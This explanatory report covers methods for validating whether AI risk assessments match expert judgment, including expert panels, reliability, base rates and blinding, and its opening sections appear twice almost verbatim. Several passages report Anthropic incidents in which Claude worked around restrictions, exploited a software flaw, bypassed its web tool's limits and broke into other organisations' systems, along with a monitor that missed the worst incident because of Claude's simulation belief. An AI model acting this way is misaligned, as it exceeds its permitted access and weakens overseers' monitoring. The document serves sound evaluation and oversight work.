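# How to validate claims that AI risk assessments match human expert judgment

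## What the claim says and what would make it true

An AI risk assessment is an AI system's judgment of how likely or how severe a harm is. Organisations use them to sort incident reports, to rate how harmful other AI systems' outputs are, and to estimate the chance of events like a cyberattack. Specialists used to do all of this work and still do much of it. The AI system that replaces them is usually a large language model, and researchers call a language model an LLM judge when it rates or labels material that people would otherwise rate. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that the term strictly covers models that grade other models, but they use it for any rating task that people traditionally did. The wider sense is more useful here.

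Human experts are scarce and slow, so AI systems that assess risk often come with the claim that their assessments match expert judgment. Validating this claim means having experts and the model rate the same cases separately, then comparing their ratings by a rule chosen beforehand. Much of the method comes from medicine, where every new diagnostic test raises the same question. The comparison is fairly easy to run, but it is harder to say what a good result establishes, because "match" has several meanings and a model can satisfy one while failing another.

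### A team with too many reports

For example, staff and automated monitors at an AI developer might send its safety team reports of a model doing something it should not have done. Three experts read every report and mark it "high risk" or "not high risk". Someone investigates the high-risk reports the same day, and the rest wait in a queue. The team wants a model to do the marking instead of the experts.

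The reports might look like those in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company's model, Claude, had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web tool. Anthropic judged all of this "significantly less severe" than earlier incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The team in the example has to make similar judgments about severity every day.

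The reason to have a model assess risk is the volume of material. When Anthropic searched for more break-ins in 2026, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts of its models at work, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At five minutes each, people would have needed about 770,000 hours to read the flagged transcripts.

### What the model hands over

A choice between two labels is about the simplest form a risk assessment can take. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses language models to classify news reports of AI failures, scores each incident's severity from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic") across ten types of harm. A model can also return a probability, a ranking of which reports to read first, or a written analysis of what went wrong and how much it matters.

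What counts as agreement depends on the form of the assessment, such as a ranking or a score. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of disability-related harms in language models, four people rated how harmful a set of prompts was. They ranked the categories of harm in almost exactly the same order (a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is identical), yet one rater's median score was 2 and another's was 4. The choice of rater would therefore matter little for deciding which kinds of harm to tackle first. But if every prompt that scored 3 or more were escalated, the rater with the higher median would escalate many more prompts than the one with the lower median.

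A model's probabilities can correlate with experts' probabilities without matching them. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson, Raman and colleagues' *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) found it promising that language models playing the part of experts can give risk estimates "highly correlated" with those of human experts. But the correlation would be perfect even if every probability the model gave was ten times the experts'.

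### Four things "matches experts" can mean

For the safety team, the claim could be any of these:

- The model agrees with the panel's verdict: it gives a report the label that the three experts settled on.
- The model differs from the experts no more than they differ from one another.
- The model can replace one of them in a stated use, here deciding which reports someone investigates today.
- The model is as accurate as they are: it is right about which reports are dangerous at least as often.

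Most studies measure agreement with a verdict. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Several people rate each item, the researchers merge those ratings into a single "gold label", and the model's score is how often it matches that label. This works when each item has one correct rating, but often more than one rating is reasonable. Two experts out of three might call the link-shortener report "not high risk" while the third has a good argument for the opposite. After the merge, a model that agreed with the third expert is marked wrong. When Guerdan and colleagues used five commercial models to rate toxic comments, the judge they selected with the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for several reasonable answers.

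Comparing the model with the spread among experts avoids some of this, since disagreement that the experts also show doesn't count against the model. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, gives a typical example. Six people labelled 90 model responses, with two people labelling each one. The LLM judge agreed with a human rater about as often as two human raters agreed with each other (86.7% and 88.9% of the time).

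A model's match with expert judgment means more when the experts agree with each other. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers classified ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Several models met that baseline, but I would not read much into this because the reviewers barely shared a standard for judging severity.

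## What the claim says and what would make it true

An AI risk assessment is an AI system's judgment of how likely or how severe a harm is. Organisations use these assessments to sort incident reports, to rate how harmful the outputs of other AI systems are, and to estimate the chance of events like a cyberattack. Specialists used to do all of this work and still do much of it. The system that takes over from them is usually a large language model, and researchers call a language model that rates or labels material in place of people an LLM judge. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that the term strictly covers models that grade other models, but they use it for any rating task that people traditionally did. This report uses it in the same wider sense.

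Human experts are scarce and slow, so AI systems that assess risk often come with a claim that their assessments match the experts'. Validating the claim means having experts and the model rate the same cases separately, then comparing the ratings by a rule chosen beforehand. Much of the method comes from medicine, where the same question arises for every new diagnostic test. The comparison is fairly easy to run, but it is harder to say what a good result establishes, because "match" has several meanings and a model can satisfy one while failing another.

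### A team with too many reports

For example, a safety team at an AI developer might receive reports from staff and automated monitors that a model did something it should not have done. Three experts read every report and mark it "high risk" or "not high risk". Someone investigates high-risk reports the same day, and the rest wait in a queue. The team wants a model to do the marking instead.

The reports might look like the ones in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company's model, Claude, had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web tool. Anthropic judged these actions "significantly less severe" than earlier incidents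 in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The team in the example has to make similar judgments about severity every day.

The reason to use a model for risk assessment is the volume of material. In 2026, Anthropic searched for more break-ins by scanning roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. At five minutes each, people would have needed about 770,000 hours to read those.

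### What the model hands over

In roughly its simplest form, a risk assessment assigns one of two labels. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses language models to classify reports of AI failures, rates the severity of each incident on an ordered scale from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic") for each of ten types of harm. A model can also return a probability, a ranking of which reports to read first, or a written analysis of what went wrong and how much it matters.

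What counts as agreement depends on the form of the assessment. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of disability-related harms in language models, four people rated how harmful a set of prompts was. They ranked the categories of harm in almost exactly the same order (a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is identical), yet their median scores ranged from 2 to 4. Any of the four raters' scores would work for deciding which kinds of harm to tackle first, but the choice of rater would matter a great deal if everything scoring 3 or more had to be escalated.

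A model's probabilities can also correlate with experts' probabilities without matching them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants in the expert workshop behind it found it promising that language models playing experts can give risk estimates "highly correlated" with those of human experts. The correlation would be perfect even if every probability the model gave were ten times the experts' figure.

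### Four things "matches experts" can mean

For the safety team, the claim could be any of these:

- The model agrees with the panel's verdict: it gives a report the label that the three experts settled on.
- The model differs from the experts no more than they differ from one another.
- The model can replace one of them in a stated use, here deciding which reports someone investigates today.
- The model is as accurate as they are: it is right about which reports are dangerous at least as often.

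Studies of LLM judges commonly measure agreement with a verdict. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which several people rate each item and the researchers merge those ratings into a single "gold label", then score the model on how often it matches that label. This works when each item has one correct rating, which is often not the case. Two experts out of three might call the link-shortener report "not high risk" while the third has a good argument for the opposite. After the merge, a model that agreed with the third expert is marked wrong. When Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate toxicity, the judge they picked with the usual procedure performed 34% worse than the one they picked by allowing for several reasonable answers.

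Comparing the model with the spread among experts avoids some of this, since it doesn't penalize the model for disagreement that the experts show too. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, reports a typical comparison. Six people labelled 90 model responses, with two people labelling each response. The LLM judge agreed with a human rater 86.7% of the time, about as often as two human raters agreed with each other (88.9%).

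The value of matching expert judgment depends on how well the experts agree with each other. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers classified ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Several models met that baseline, but this shows little because the reviewers had barely established a common standard of severity.

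High overall agreement can also hide poor agreement on one part of an assessment. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) had a model decide whether incident reports matched a question about injuries from self-driving vehicles. On the overall decision, the model agreed with people more (0.69, on the same kind of scale) than people agreed with each other (0.56). On one part of that decision, whether the report described the right kind of harmful event, the model's agreement with people was only 0.51, compared with 0.80 between people. They call the exercise a sanity check and not a test of equivalence, which seems right for three human raters and a single run of one model.

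The claim that a model can do a human rater's job, and so replace them, needs its own test. Calderon and colleagues compare the model with each human rater in turn and check which of the two agrees more closely with the remaining raters. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) applied a later test of this kind to 201 model-dataset pairs. The models passed in 71 of them, or 95 with the best prompt for each.

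### How the claims come apart

Suppose the team tests its model on 100 old reports, and three experts each mark ten of them as high risk. All three experts agree on four reports, each pair agrees on two more that the third didn't mark, and each expert marks two that nobody else did. The panel rates a report as high risk when at least two experts mark it, so it rates ten as high risk. The model marks three, all of them among the four that every expert marked.

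The model then gives the same label as the panel on 93 reports out of 100. It also agrees with any single expert on 93, while any two experts agree with each other on 92, so both claims about agreement hold. But of the ten reports that an expert marks, a colleague also marks six and the model marks three. If the model takes over the marking, seven of the panel's ten high-risk reports go into the queue unmarked, so it can't replace the experts for same-day triage.

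The numbers look better than they should because the base rate, the share of cases that are high risk (in truth or by the experts' judgment), is only 10%. A program that marked every report "not high risk" would agree with the panel on 90 of the 100 reports.

The same example shows the difference between inter-rater agreement and reliability. Inter-rater agreement is how often independent raters give the same case the same rating, and any two of these experts agree on 92 in 100 reports. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the cases, rather than from differences between the raters or noise. The experts' agreement is high mainly because they all leave the same harmless reports unmarked. Their reliability is less impressive, because whether a report is marked depends heavily on who reads it. Three experts who never marked anything would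 agree perfectly, but their ratings would carry no information about the reports.

The model could be adequate for a different use. If the experts still read every report and the model only decided which ones they read first, its three marks would all be ones the panel endorsed, and it would do no harm. Jackson and colleagues make the general point that the same risk model can be good enough for one purpose and inadequate for another.

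### Why experts are the standard, and what that costs

None of this measures accuracy, because nobody in the example has checked which reports were dangerous, and usually nobody can. Jackson and colleagues note that an actuary can compare a model of flood risk with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Waiting for the outcomes would defeat the purpose of the models. The safety team has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Serious harm is rare, it may surface months after the report, and a successful investigation prevents the harm that would have shown the expert was right. So the experts' judgment is used in place of the outcome.

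Medical studies of diagnostic accuracy define a population, an index test (the method under test), a reference standard to compare it with, and the outcomes of the comparison (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021, *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*). For the safety team, the population is the reports it will receive, the index test is the model together with its instructions, and the reference standard is the panel's verdict. Analysts then treat the standard as if it were always right and attribute every disagreement to the index test, though Pavlou and colleagues note that such perfect standards are rare. As a result, a model that shares the experts' mistakes looks better than it is, and one whose mistakes are independent of theirs can look worse.

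The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is stricter about terminology. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present, according to the opinion and practice of the field. An expert panel may be able to construct one. If the comparison method falls short of that standard, developers should report agreement rather than accuracy, because "two tests could agree and both be wrong." A new test that is better than the old method will also disagree with it, and the FDA knows of no statistical way to distinguish a better test from a bad one in this situation.

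The incidents at Anthropic show how people and a model could share an error. In July 2026 the company described three break-ins as closer to operational failures because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that its own staff had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic also tested new automated monitors that read Claude's written reasoning, and these would have missed the most worrying incident because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The monitor's result would have matched the July analysts' judgment on that point, but only because both relied too much on Claude's account.

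Agreement with experts is the same as accuracy only if the experts' judgment defines the correct label. That would be true if "high risk" just meant "our experts would want to see this today". Omar and colleagues note that many rating tasks work this way. But a safety team presumably means that the behaviour could do serious damage if left alone. Whether it could is a matter of fact, and three experts can all get it wrong.

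### What to settle before collecting data

The FDA advises developers to decide before measuring anything whether to report accuracy or agreement. The safety team should write down that choice and the intended use of the assessments, such as same-day triage in which no human reads the items the model doesn't flag.

The cases should be reports as they actually arrive, including dull and ambiguous ones. A set made up of obvious disasters and obvious trivia tends to overstate performance. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of 184 diagnostic studies in which designs that recruited sick and healthy people separately overestimated performance threefold. The team also needs held-out cases that nobody has used to write or tune the model's instructions. MIT's pilot had none. Its researchers revised the instructions for one taxonomy after seeing the errors on the ten incidents, and the best model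 then reached the human baseline on all five taxonomies on those same incidents. They plan to hold some cases back next time.

The team has to decide who sits on the panel, how many experts read each report, and how to combine their marks into a verdict. The FDA wants a constructed standard to be independent of the new method's results and ideally finished before anyone collects a specimen.

The team also needs to choose a statistic and a passing mark before it sees the results. In the worked example, the model matches the expert on 93 of 100 labels but catches only three of the ten reports the expert marked, so a team that chose its statistic afterwards could pick whichever one gave the answer it wanted. More complex statistics such as kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, don't prevent this. Calderon and colleagues complain that no established criterion turns the usual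 measures into a yes or a no, so the team has to set its own cut-off. If it knows from earlier work that a colleague catches about six of every ten reports an expert marks, it might require the model to catch at least five. The model in the example catches three, so it fails.

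## Choosing and running the expert panel

If the safety team scores its model against three experts, the score could depend on which experts it chooses and what rules they work under. Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades, because they often use panels to diagnose conditions that no single test can settle, such as dementia and heart failure, and they haven't agreed on a method. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies and counted 17 different combinations of first assessment, decision rule and way of handling disagreement. Of those studies, 67 (83%) left out information needed to repeat the panel's work. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, 2025) updated the review with 318 later studies, 31%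 of which tested software such as AI. It found similar gaps, and in 21% of the studies it was unclear how the panel had reached its decisions.

### Who sits on the panel

The team should first ask what knowledge someone needs to label a report correctly. Judging whether a model's commands could have damaged a server takes security experience, while a privacy lawyer is better suited to judge the sensitive form. Three security engineers would probably agree with each other more than a mixed panel would, but they could all miss the same legal problem, and their high agreement would make the reference standard look better than it is. Members of a mixed panel can instead disagree because of their different training, as may have happened in a medical trial described in *Test evaluation trials present different challenges for trial managers*.

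It can help to split the question into parts that different specialists can answer. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that each step of an attack works, and the damage if the attack succeeds. When experts disagree about the total, their estimates for each part show where the disagreement lies.

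Readers can't judge someone's qualifications from the word "expert" alone. Bertens and colleagues found that researchers often used the word without giving the person's profession, years of experience or familiarity with the disease being studied. Those details matter even more for AI risk, where few people's judgments have been checked against outcomes.

Readers also need to know who recruited and paid the experts. Kellerhuis and colleagues did not collect either fact from the studies they reviewed. A developer has a conflict of interest when it recruits the panel that its own model has to match. It could choose people who share its view of what counts as dangerous, or drop a member whose ratings lower the model's score. Employees on the panel may also share the assumptions of the colleagues who wrote the model's instructions. The team can limit these problems by having someone outside the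 project choose the panel, fixing the membership before anyone rates a report, and paying experts for their time regardless of the result.

Most medical panels are small. Of the 63 studies in the first review that reported panel size, 29 used two experts and 18 used three. Bertens and colleagues consider this low, because researchers convene a panel when the diagnosis is difficult. In the later review, three was the most common number. The right number depends on how much the experts disagree, so the team needs some trial ratings before choosing it. Ideally, the same people then rate every report, because otherwise a change in the labels may only reflect a change of panel.

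### Training and first ratings

Experts who are new to a severity scale will interpret it differently without training. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust et al., 2026), three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales, discussing what each point meant, and comparing their ratings of practice examples before they rated chatbot responses. Practice examples have to come from outside the test set. The team should also write down every clarification from training and give it to the model, so that the experts and the model follow the same instructions.

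Too much training may make experts' ratings less independent. Jafari and colleagues warn that experts who discuss a scale for long enough may converge on one view, and their ratings would then measure conformity.

After training, each expert should rate every report alone, and someone should lock those ratings before any discussion. In *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections*, three physicians labelled each patient's infection without seeing one another's labels, so that group pressure or a dominant personality couldn't sway them. They could also choose "indeterminate" instead of guessing.

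The safety team has to decide how much information the experts see. *Symptom checkers*, a paper on apps that advise people whether to seek care, describes panels that wait for follow-up information and then judge what the right advice would have been. The team could do this with reports whose investigations have finished. The labels would probably be closer to the truth, but the experts would know things that the model didn't, so the model could score low because it lacked information, even if its judgment was as good as theirs.

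### From several ratings to one label

The rule for combining ratings can change a model's score a great deal, even when the model's output stays the same. In the earlier example of 100 reports, ten are high risk by majority vote, four if the experts must be unanimous, and 16 if one expert's mark is enough. The model marked three of the unanimous four and none of the other 12 that any expert marked, so it catches 75% of the high-risk reports under unanimity, 30% under majority vote and 19% when one mark is enough.

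Kellerhuis and colleagues found studies that dropped the reports on which experts disagreed. They strongly advise against this because it removes the hard cases and so overstates accuracy. Here, dropping the 12 such reports would leave 88, and the model would match the panel on 87 of them.

A majority vote hides how close the vote was. An average reflects differences of degree but can hide a split: severity scores of 1, 1 and 5 have the same mean as 2, 2 and 3, even though one expert in the first set thinks the incident was catastrophic. Keeping the individual ratings solves both problems and takes almost no extra work.

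In a consensus meeting, by contrast, experts can change their minds. This helps when one of them has spotted a line in the log that the others missed, but does harm when the others defer to whoever is most senior or insistent. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* names the influence of "strong personalities" as one reason a test's measured accuracy can depend on how the panel worked.

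In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* (Handels, Wolfs and colleagues, 2014), three clinicians each assessed 11 memory-clinic patients from written summaries that included two years of follow-up. They then met to discuss the patients they had disagreed about. Average agreement rose from 52% to 94%, but average confidence was 85% both before and after the meeting. One of the three thought that they hadn't contributed equally to the discussion. There was no better diagnosis to compare theirs with, so the rise in agreement doesn't show that their diagnoses became more accurate. The sample was also very small.

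If nobody keeps the experts' first ratings, nobody can tell how much a meeting changed them. For example, *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* tested AI software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. The dataset contained only the radiologists' consensus labels, so the researchers couldn't calculate how often the radiologists had agreed beforehand. They had to explore the effect of labelling errors by assuming a range of error rates.

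Structured protocols are designed to let experts exchange information with less social pressure. In the Delphi method, experts rate privately, a facilitator shows them an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and they rate again, usually for two or more rounds. An expert's rank has less influence because the others don't know who gave which answer, though experts can still move towards the middle after seeing the group's answers. Handels and colleagues call their procedure an adjusted Delphi, but it ended in a face-to-face discussion that aimed for consensus, so it has the same weaknesses as an ordinary meeting.

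IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified Delphi method. Each expert looks into the question and gives a private first estimate. The group then compares the estimates and discusses why they differ, but the experts don't have to agree. Each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the facilitator combines these mathematically. Murray and colleagues use IDEA for their models of AI risk, where each expert gives a most likely value and a range around it. They then run simulations that sample from the individual experts' estimates, so the final figure reflects the experts' uncertainty.

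| Method | What it preserves | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common label | A narrow vote and the minority's reasons |
| Average | Differences of degree | A split between two camps |
| Consensus meeting | Facts that only one expert noticed | First opinions and deference to a colleague |
| Delphi | Private ratings from every round | Drift towards the group's middle |
| IDEA | Private estimates before and after discussion | The spread, if researchers publish only the combined figure |

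Bertens and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether experts should decide together or separately. For the safety team, a reasonable compromise is to have each expert mark the reports independently, discuss only the contested ones as a group, and then mark those again in private. The clinicians in the memory study took nearly nine minutes to discuss a case. At that pace, discussing the 12 contested reports would take under two hours, compared with more than 14 hours for all 100. The team could also include a few reports on which everyone agreed in the discussion, in case the experts had all made the same mistake.

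### Forcing a yes or no

Same-day triage needs a yes or a no for every report, and most panels give only that. Experts recorded how certain they were in just 5% of the studies that Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed. Jenniskens (2019), in *Evaluation of prediction models and diagnostic tests*, shows why recording certainty matters with an example in which 400 of 1,000 people have a disease. A new test is right for 80% of those who have it and 80% of those who don't. The panel judges each person from two other pieces of evidence, one right 80% of the time and the other 90%. It works out each person's chance of disease perfectly, then labels everyone above 50% as ill.

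| Evidence | People | Chance of disease | Panel's label | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 300 | 96% | Ill | 12 |
| Only the stronger positive | 120 | 60% | Ill | 48 |
| Only the weaker positive | 140 | 23% | Healthy | 32 |
| Neither positive | 440 | 2% | Healthy | 8 |

The panel mislabels 100 people, 80 of them in the two uncertain groups. Measured against these labels, the new test appears to correctly identify 71.4% of the ill and 75.9% of the healthy, when the true figure for both is 80%. The panel's errors lowered the test's measured accuracy even though the panel reasoned as well as anyone could from its evidence.

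Recording the probabilities would have let an analyst see that the test was working as it should. In the group with a 60% chance of disease, a test that is right 80% of the time should come out positive for 56% of people (48% who are ill and 8% who aren't). An analyst who knew only that the panel had called the whole group ill would count every negative result as a miss.

Jenniskens and colleagues also simulated harder conditions. When the panel had four pieces of evidence, each right 70% of the time, and 20% of people had the disease, the same test appeared to catch only 60% of cases. In these simulations, the test and the panel make unrelated errors. But a language model that reads the same written report as the experts may well share their mistakes, so the safety team can't assume that forced labels will understate its model's performance.

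The remedy is to ask each expert for a probability or a confidence rating along with the label. If experts gave only labels, their disagreement can be a rough substitute. *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations* combined three independent diagnoses of each patient in a sepsis study into a confidence level for that patient's label.

### Three psychiatrists with one rubric

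The study by Jafari and colleagues shows how much qualified experts can disagree, even after training. Four language models had written 360 responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. Three psychiatrists independently scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. Two factors covered the severity and likelihood of harm, and the other six covered qualities such as correctness, empathy and clarity about the limits of an AI system.

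The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors. They follow the convention that an ICC below 0.40 is poor. The ICC was 0.186 for severity of harm and 0.161 for likelihood of harm, so the ratings closest to a risk assessment were among the least reliable.

Disagreement was generally greatest on the most safety-critical responses, as Jafari and colleagues emphasise, but the pattern is weaker than that suggests. The average spread of the three ratings was 0.598 points for responses that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for responses about ADHD. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale. Responses that might reinforce hallucinations had a slightly larger spread than those about suicide. Responses about distorted body image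 produced almost as little disagreement as those about ADHD, even though eating disorders can also be fatal.

Low reliability could mean that the experts measured badly or that they measured different things. Jafari and colleagues argue for the second explanation, and their best evidence is the factor on boundaries and disclaimers. One psychiatrist gave high marks only to responses that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. They applied these standards to the same 360 responses. The first psychiatrist scored 332 of them as 2, including 163 of the 170 that the second had scored as 4.

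The case is weaker for the other factors. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so nobody knows how consistently they would rate the same response again. Scores for severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, which suggests that both reflected a general impression of risk. The interviews that revealed three clinical philosophies took place after the ratings, and only one psychiatrist held each philosophy, so its effect can't be separated from personal habit. The responses may also have differed too little in quality to rank consistently, which would lower the ICC even for careful raters.

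To find out why its experts disagree, the safety team can ask them to rate some reports again a few weeks later, without seeing their earlier ratings. If they contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, the disagreement is mostly noise, and clearer instructions and more raters should help. If each expert is consistent but predictably stricter or more lenient than the others, they are probably applying different standards.

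Averaging handles differences in standards poorly. If one psychiatrist gives a 4 and another a 2 for reasons they would both defend, a model that gives a 3 matches the average but neither expert. The organisation could instead choose a standard openly and instruct every expert to apply it, but it could then claim only that the model matches experts who apply the organisation's policy. Or it could score the model against each expert separately and report all the results. Jafari and colleagues favour asking experts to state their approach before they start, and sending cases on which the experts disagree to a person for review.

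Experts sometimes disagree less when the question is more precise. The psychiatrists would presumably have agreed on the factual question of whether a response tells the user that it comes from an AI, even if they disagreed on the policy question of whether it must. Precision may also explain why people in the self-driving exercise by Mengesha and colleagues agreed much more on the kind of harmful event than on the overall decision.

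Specialists in AI incidents may not agree with each other any more than psychiatrists do. The two reviewers in MIT's pilot also agreed poorly on severity, though the pilot covered only ten incidents, too few to conclude much about the field.

### The human ceiling

When experts disagree this much, even an excellent model can't match them closely. The limit that their disagreement sets is the human ceiling, and the team can calculate it from the reliability of a single expert, *r*. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of *k* experts:

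reliability of the mean = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If *r* is 0.30, the mean rating of three experts has a reliability of 0.90 ÷ 1.60, or 0.56. With ten experts, the reliability rises to 3.00 ÷ 3.70, or 0.81, because individual quirks partly cancel out while the experts' shared judgment remains.

Even a model that reproduced the experts' shared judgment exactly couldn't predict the individual experts' quirks that remain in the panel's mean. Its correlation with that mean would therefore be the square root of the mean's reliability. For three experts, that correlation is about 0.75.

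| Experts in the panel | Reliability of their mean | Ideal model's correlation with the mean | Another expert's correlation with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.49 |

When *r* is 0.30, a model that correlates at 0.60 with a three-expert mean has reached 80% of the maximum possible correlation. It also does better than a fourth expert would, whose expected correlation is 0.41. But that is a fairly low bar, because the fourth expert's ratings contain individual quirks that an ideal model's would not.

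The formula gives 0.525 for the mean of three psychiatrists, based on their pooled single-rater reliability of 0.269, and this matches the figure Jafari and colleagues report. For severity of harm, the mean of three had a reliability of 0.406, which puts the ceiling at about 0.64. The true ceiling for a correlation would be somewhat higher, because their version of the ICC counts one rater's consistently stricter scoring as disagreement, while a correlation ignores it. The confidence interval for the 0.406 reliability runs from 0.254 to 0.529, which would put the ceiling anywhere between 0.50 and 0.73.

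A model can exceed the ceiling if it has learned the quirks of the panel's experts, for example from their past labels. The formula also treats experts as interchangeable members of one population. If they belong to two camps, a larger panel gives a more stable average of their views but doesn't show which camp is right.

The same problem affects yes-or-no labels. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* found that unreliable expert readings make a test seem to catch fewer true cases and clear fewer healthy people than it does. It recommends having several experts read the same material so analysts can measure the unreliability and correct for it.

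After a pilot, the team can estimate *r* and use the table to work out how many experts it needs. To reach a reliability of 0.80, it needs ten experts if *r* is 0.30 but only three if *r* is 0.60. The memory-clinic panel took six minutes per case for individual assessments. At that rate, ten experts would spend a total of about 100 hours on 100 reports, and three would spend about 30. Improving the instructions to raise *r* may be cheaper than hiring seven more experts.

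Researchers can also split a large workload between panels. In *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of an ear condition, researchers divided six clinicians into two panels of three and gave each panel about half of the patients. They gave 20 patients to both panels to check whether the panels agreed. This check is worth the extra work because panels from the same field can reach different answers. For example, two groups of cybersecurity experts differed in their estimates of AI risks.

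More experts can't make up for poor evidence. *Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates when using expert panels* (2025) simulated 1,944 combinations of panel and study design. On average, the error in a test's measured accuracy was the same with two, three or ten experts, while more accurate evidence reduced it markedly. This is consistent with the Spearman-Brown formula, which describes how closely a panel's mean reflects what such experts would say on average. All the simulated experts worked from the same four imperfect pieces of evidence, so misleading evidence tended to mislead them all. If the safety team's reports leave out the server logs, ten experts will produce a more stable label than three, but they will still be guessing about what the model did.

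## Blinding, for ratings and for written analyses

Experts who have to guess what a model did will take hints where they find them, and one obvious hint is the rating that they are there to check. Blinding keeps a rater from knowing the other ratings, or who produced the work being rated. A test of AI risk assessments may need it in three places:

- The experts rate each case without seeing the model's rating.
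- The model's input holds no trace of the experts' rating.
- People who grade written analyses don't know which ones a model wrote.

Careful record-keeping is enough to blind ratings, but hiding who wrote an analysis is much harder because some readers recognise a language model's writing even without a name on it.

### Keeping the ratings apart

A doctor who knows that a new test came out positive may search the reference scan more carefully for signs of disease, which is called diagnostic review bias. Pavlou and colleagues give the example of a study that compared Doppler ultrasound with venography, an X-ray of the veins. Nothing in the study indicated that the doctors had read the venograms independently of the Doppler results. A doctor who had seen a positive Doppler could have called a doubtful shadow on the venogram a clot, which would have counted as a success for the Doppler.

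A harder look can find real problems and still distort the result. Suppose the model marks ten reports as high risk, and experts who hadn't seen its marks would agree on five. If experts who see the marks reread the other five and find real problems in two, the model is counted as right about seven. But nobody reread the reports the model left unmarked, so the dangers it missed there are not found.

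The safety team could reveal the model's ratings to the experts without showing them a score. If the queue lists the reports the model flagged first, the order reveals its ratings. Some reports come from automated monitors, and if a monitor runs on the model under test, its summary reveals the model's assessment. In the extreme case, the model drafts the label and an expert only corrects it.

Information can also leak from the experts to the model. Pavlou and colleagues describe a well-designed study of virtual cystoscopy, which looks for bladder tumours on CT images. Two radiologists read the images before anyone examined the patients with conventional cystoscopy, so they could not have known its results. The safety team can copy this by running the model on each new report before an expert opens it.

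If experts have already assessed a report, its record may contain traces of their decision, such as a ticket status, a title changed to "urgent", or a lawyer copied into the thread. A quick check is to give the model everything except the text of the report. If it still predicts the experts' labels well, someone should look at which fields it is using. Some may be fair clues, such as the name of the server involved, but others may just record the experts' decision.

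### Comparing two written analyses

Two ratings of the same report are easy to compare, but two written analyses may cover different dangers, in different words and at different levels of detail. Safety engineers have standard methods for writing such analyses, two of which appear often in studies of language models.

One is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes as a structured examination of a process to find problems that may endanger people or equipment, or prevent efficient operation. In a chemical plant, a team goes through the design piece by piece and asks what would happen if, say, a pipe had no flow or too much pressure. This takes a lot of expert discussion and manual documentation (Liang and Sin, *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, 2026).

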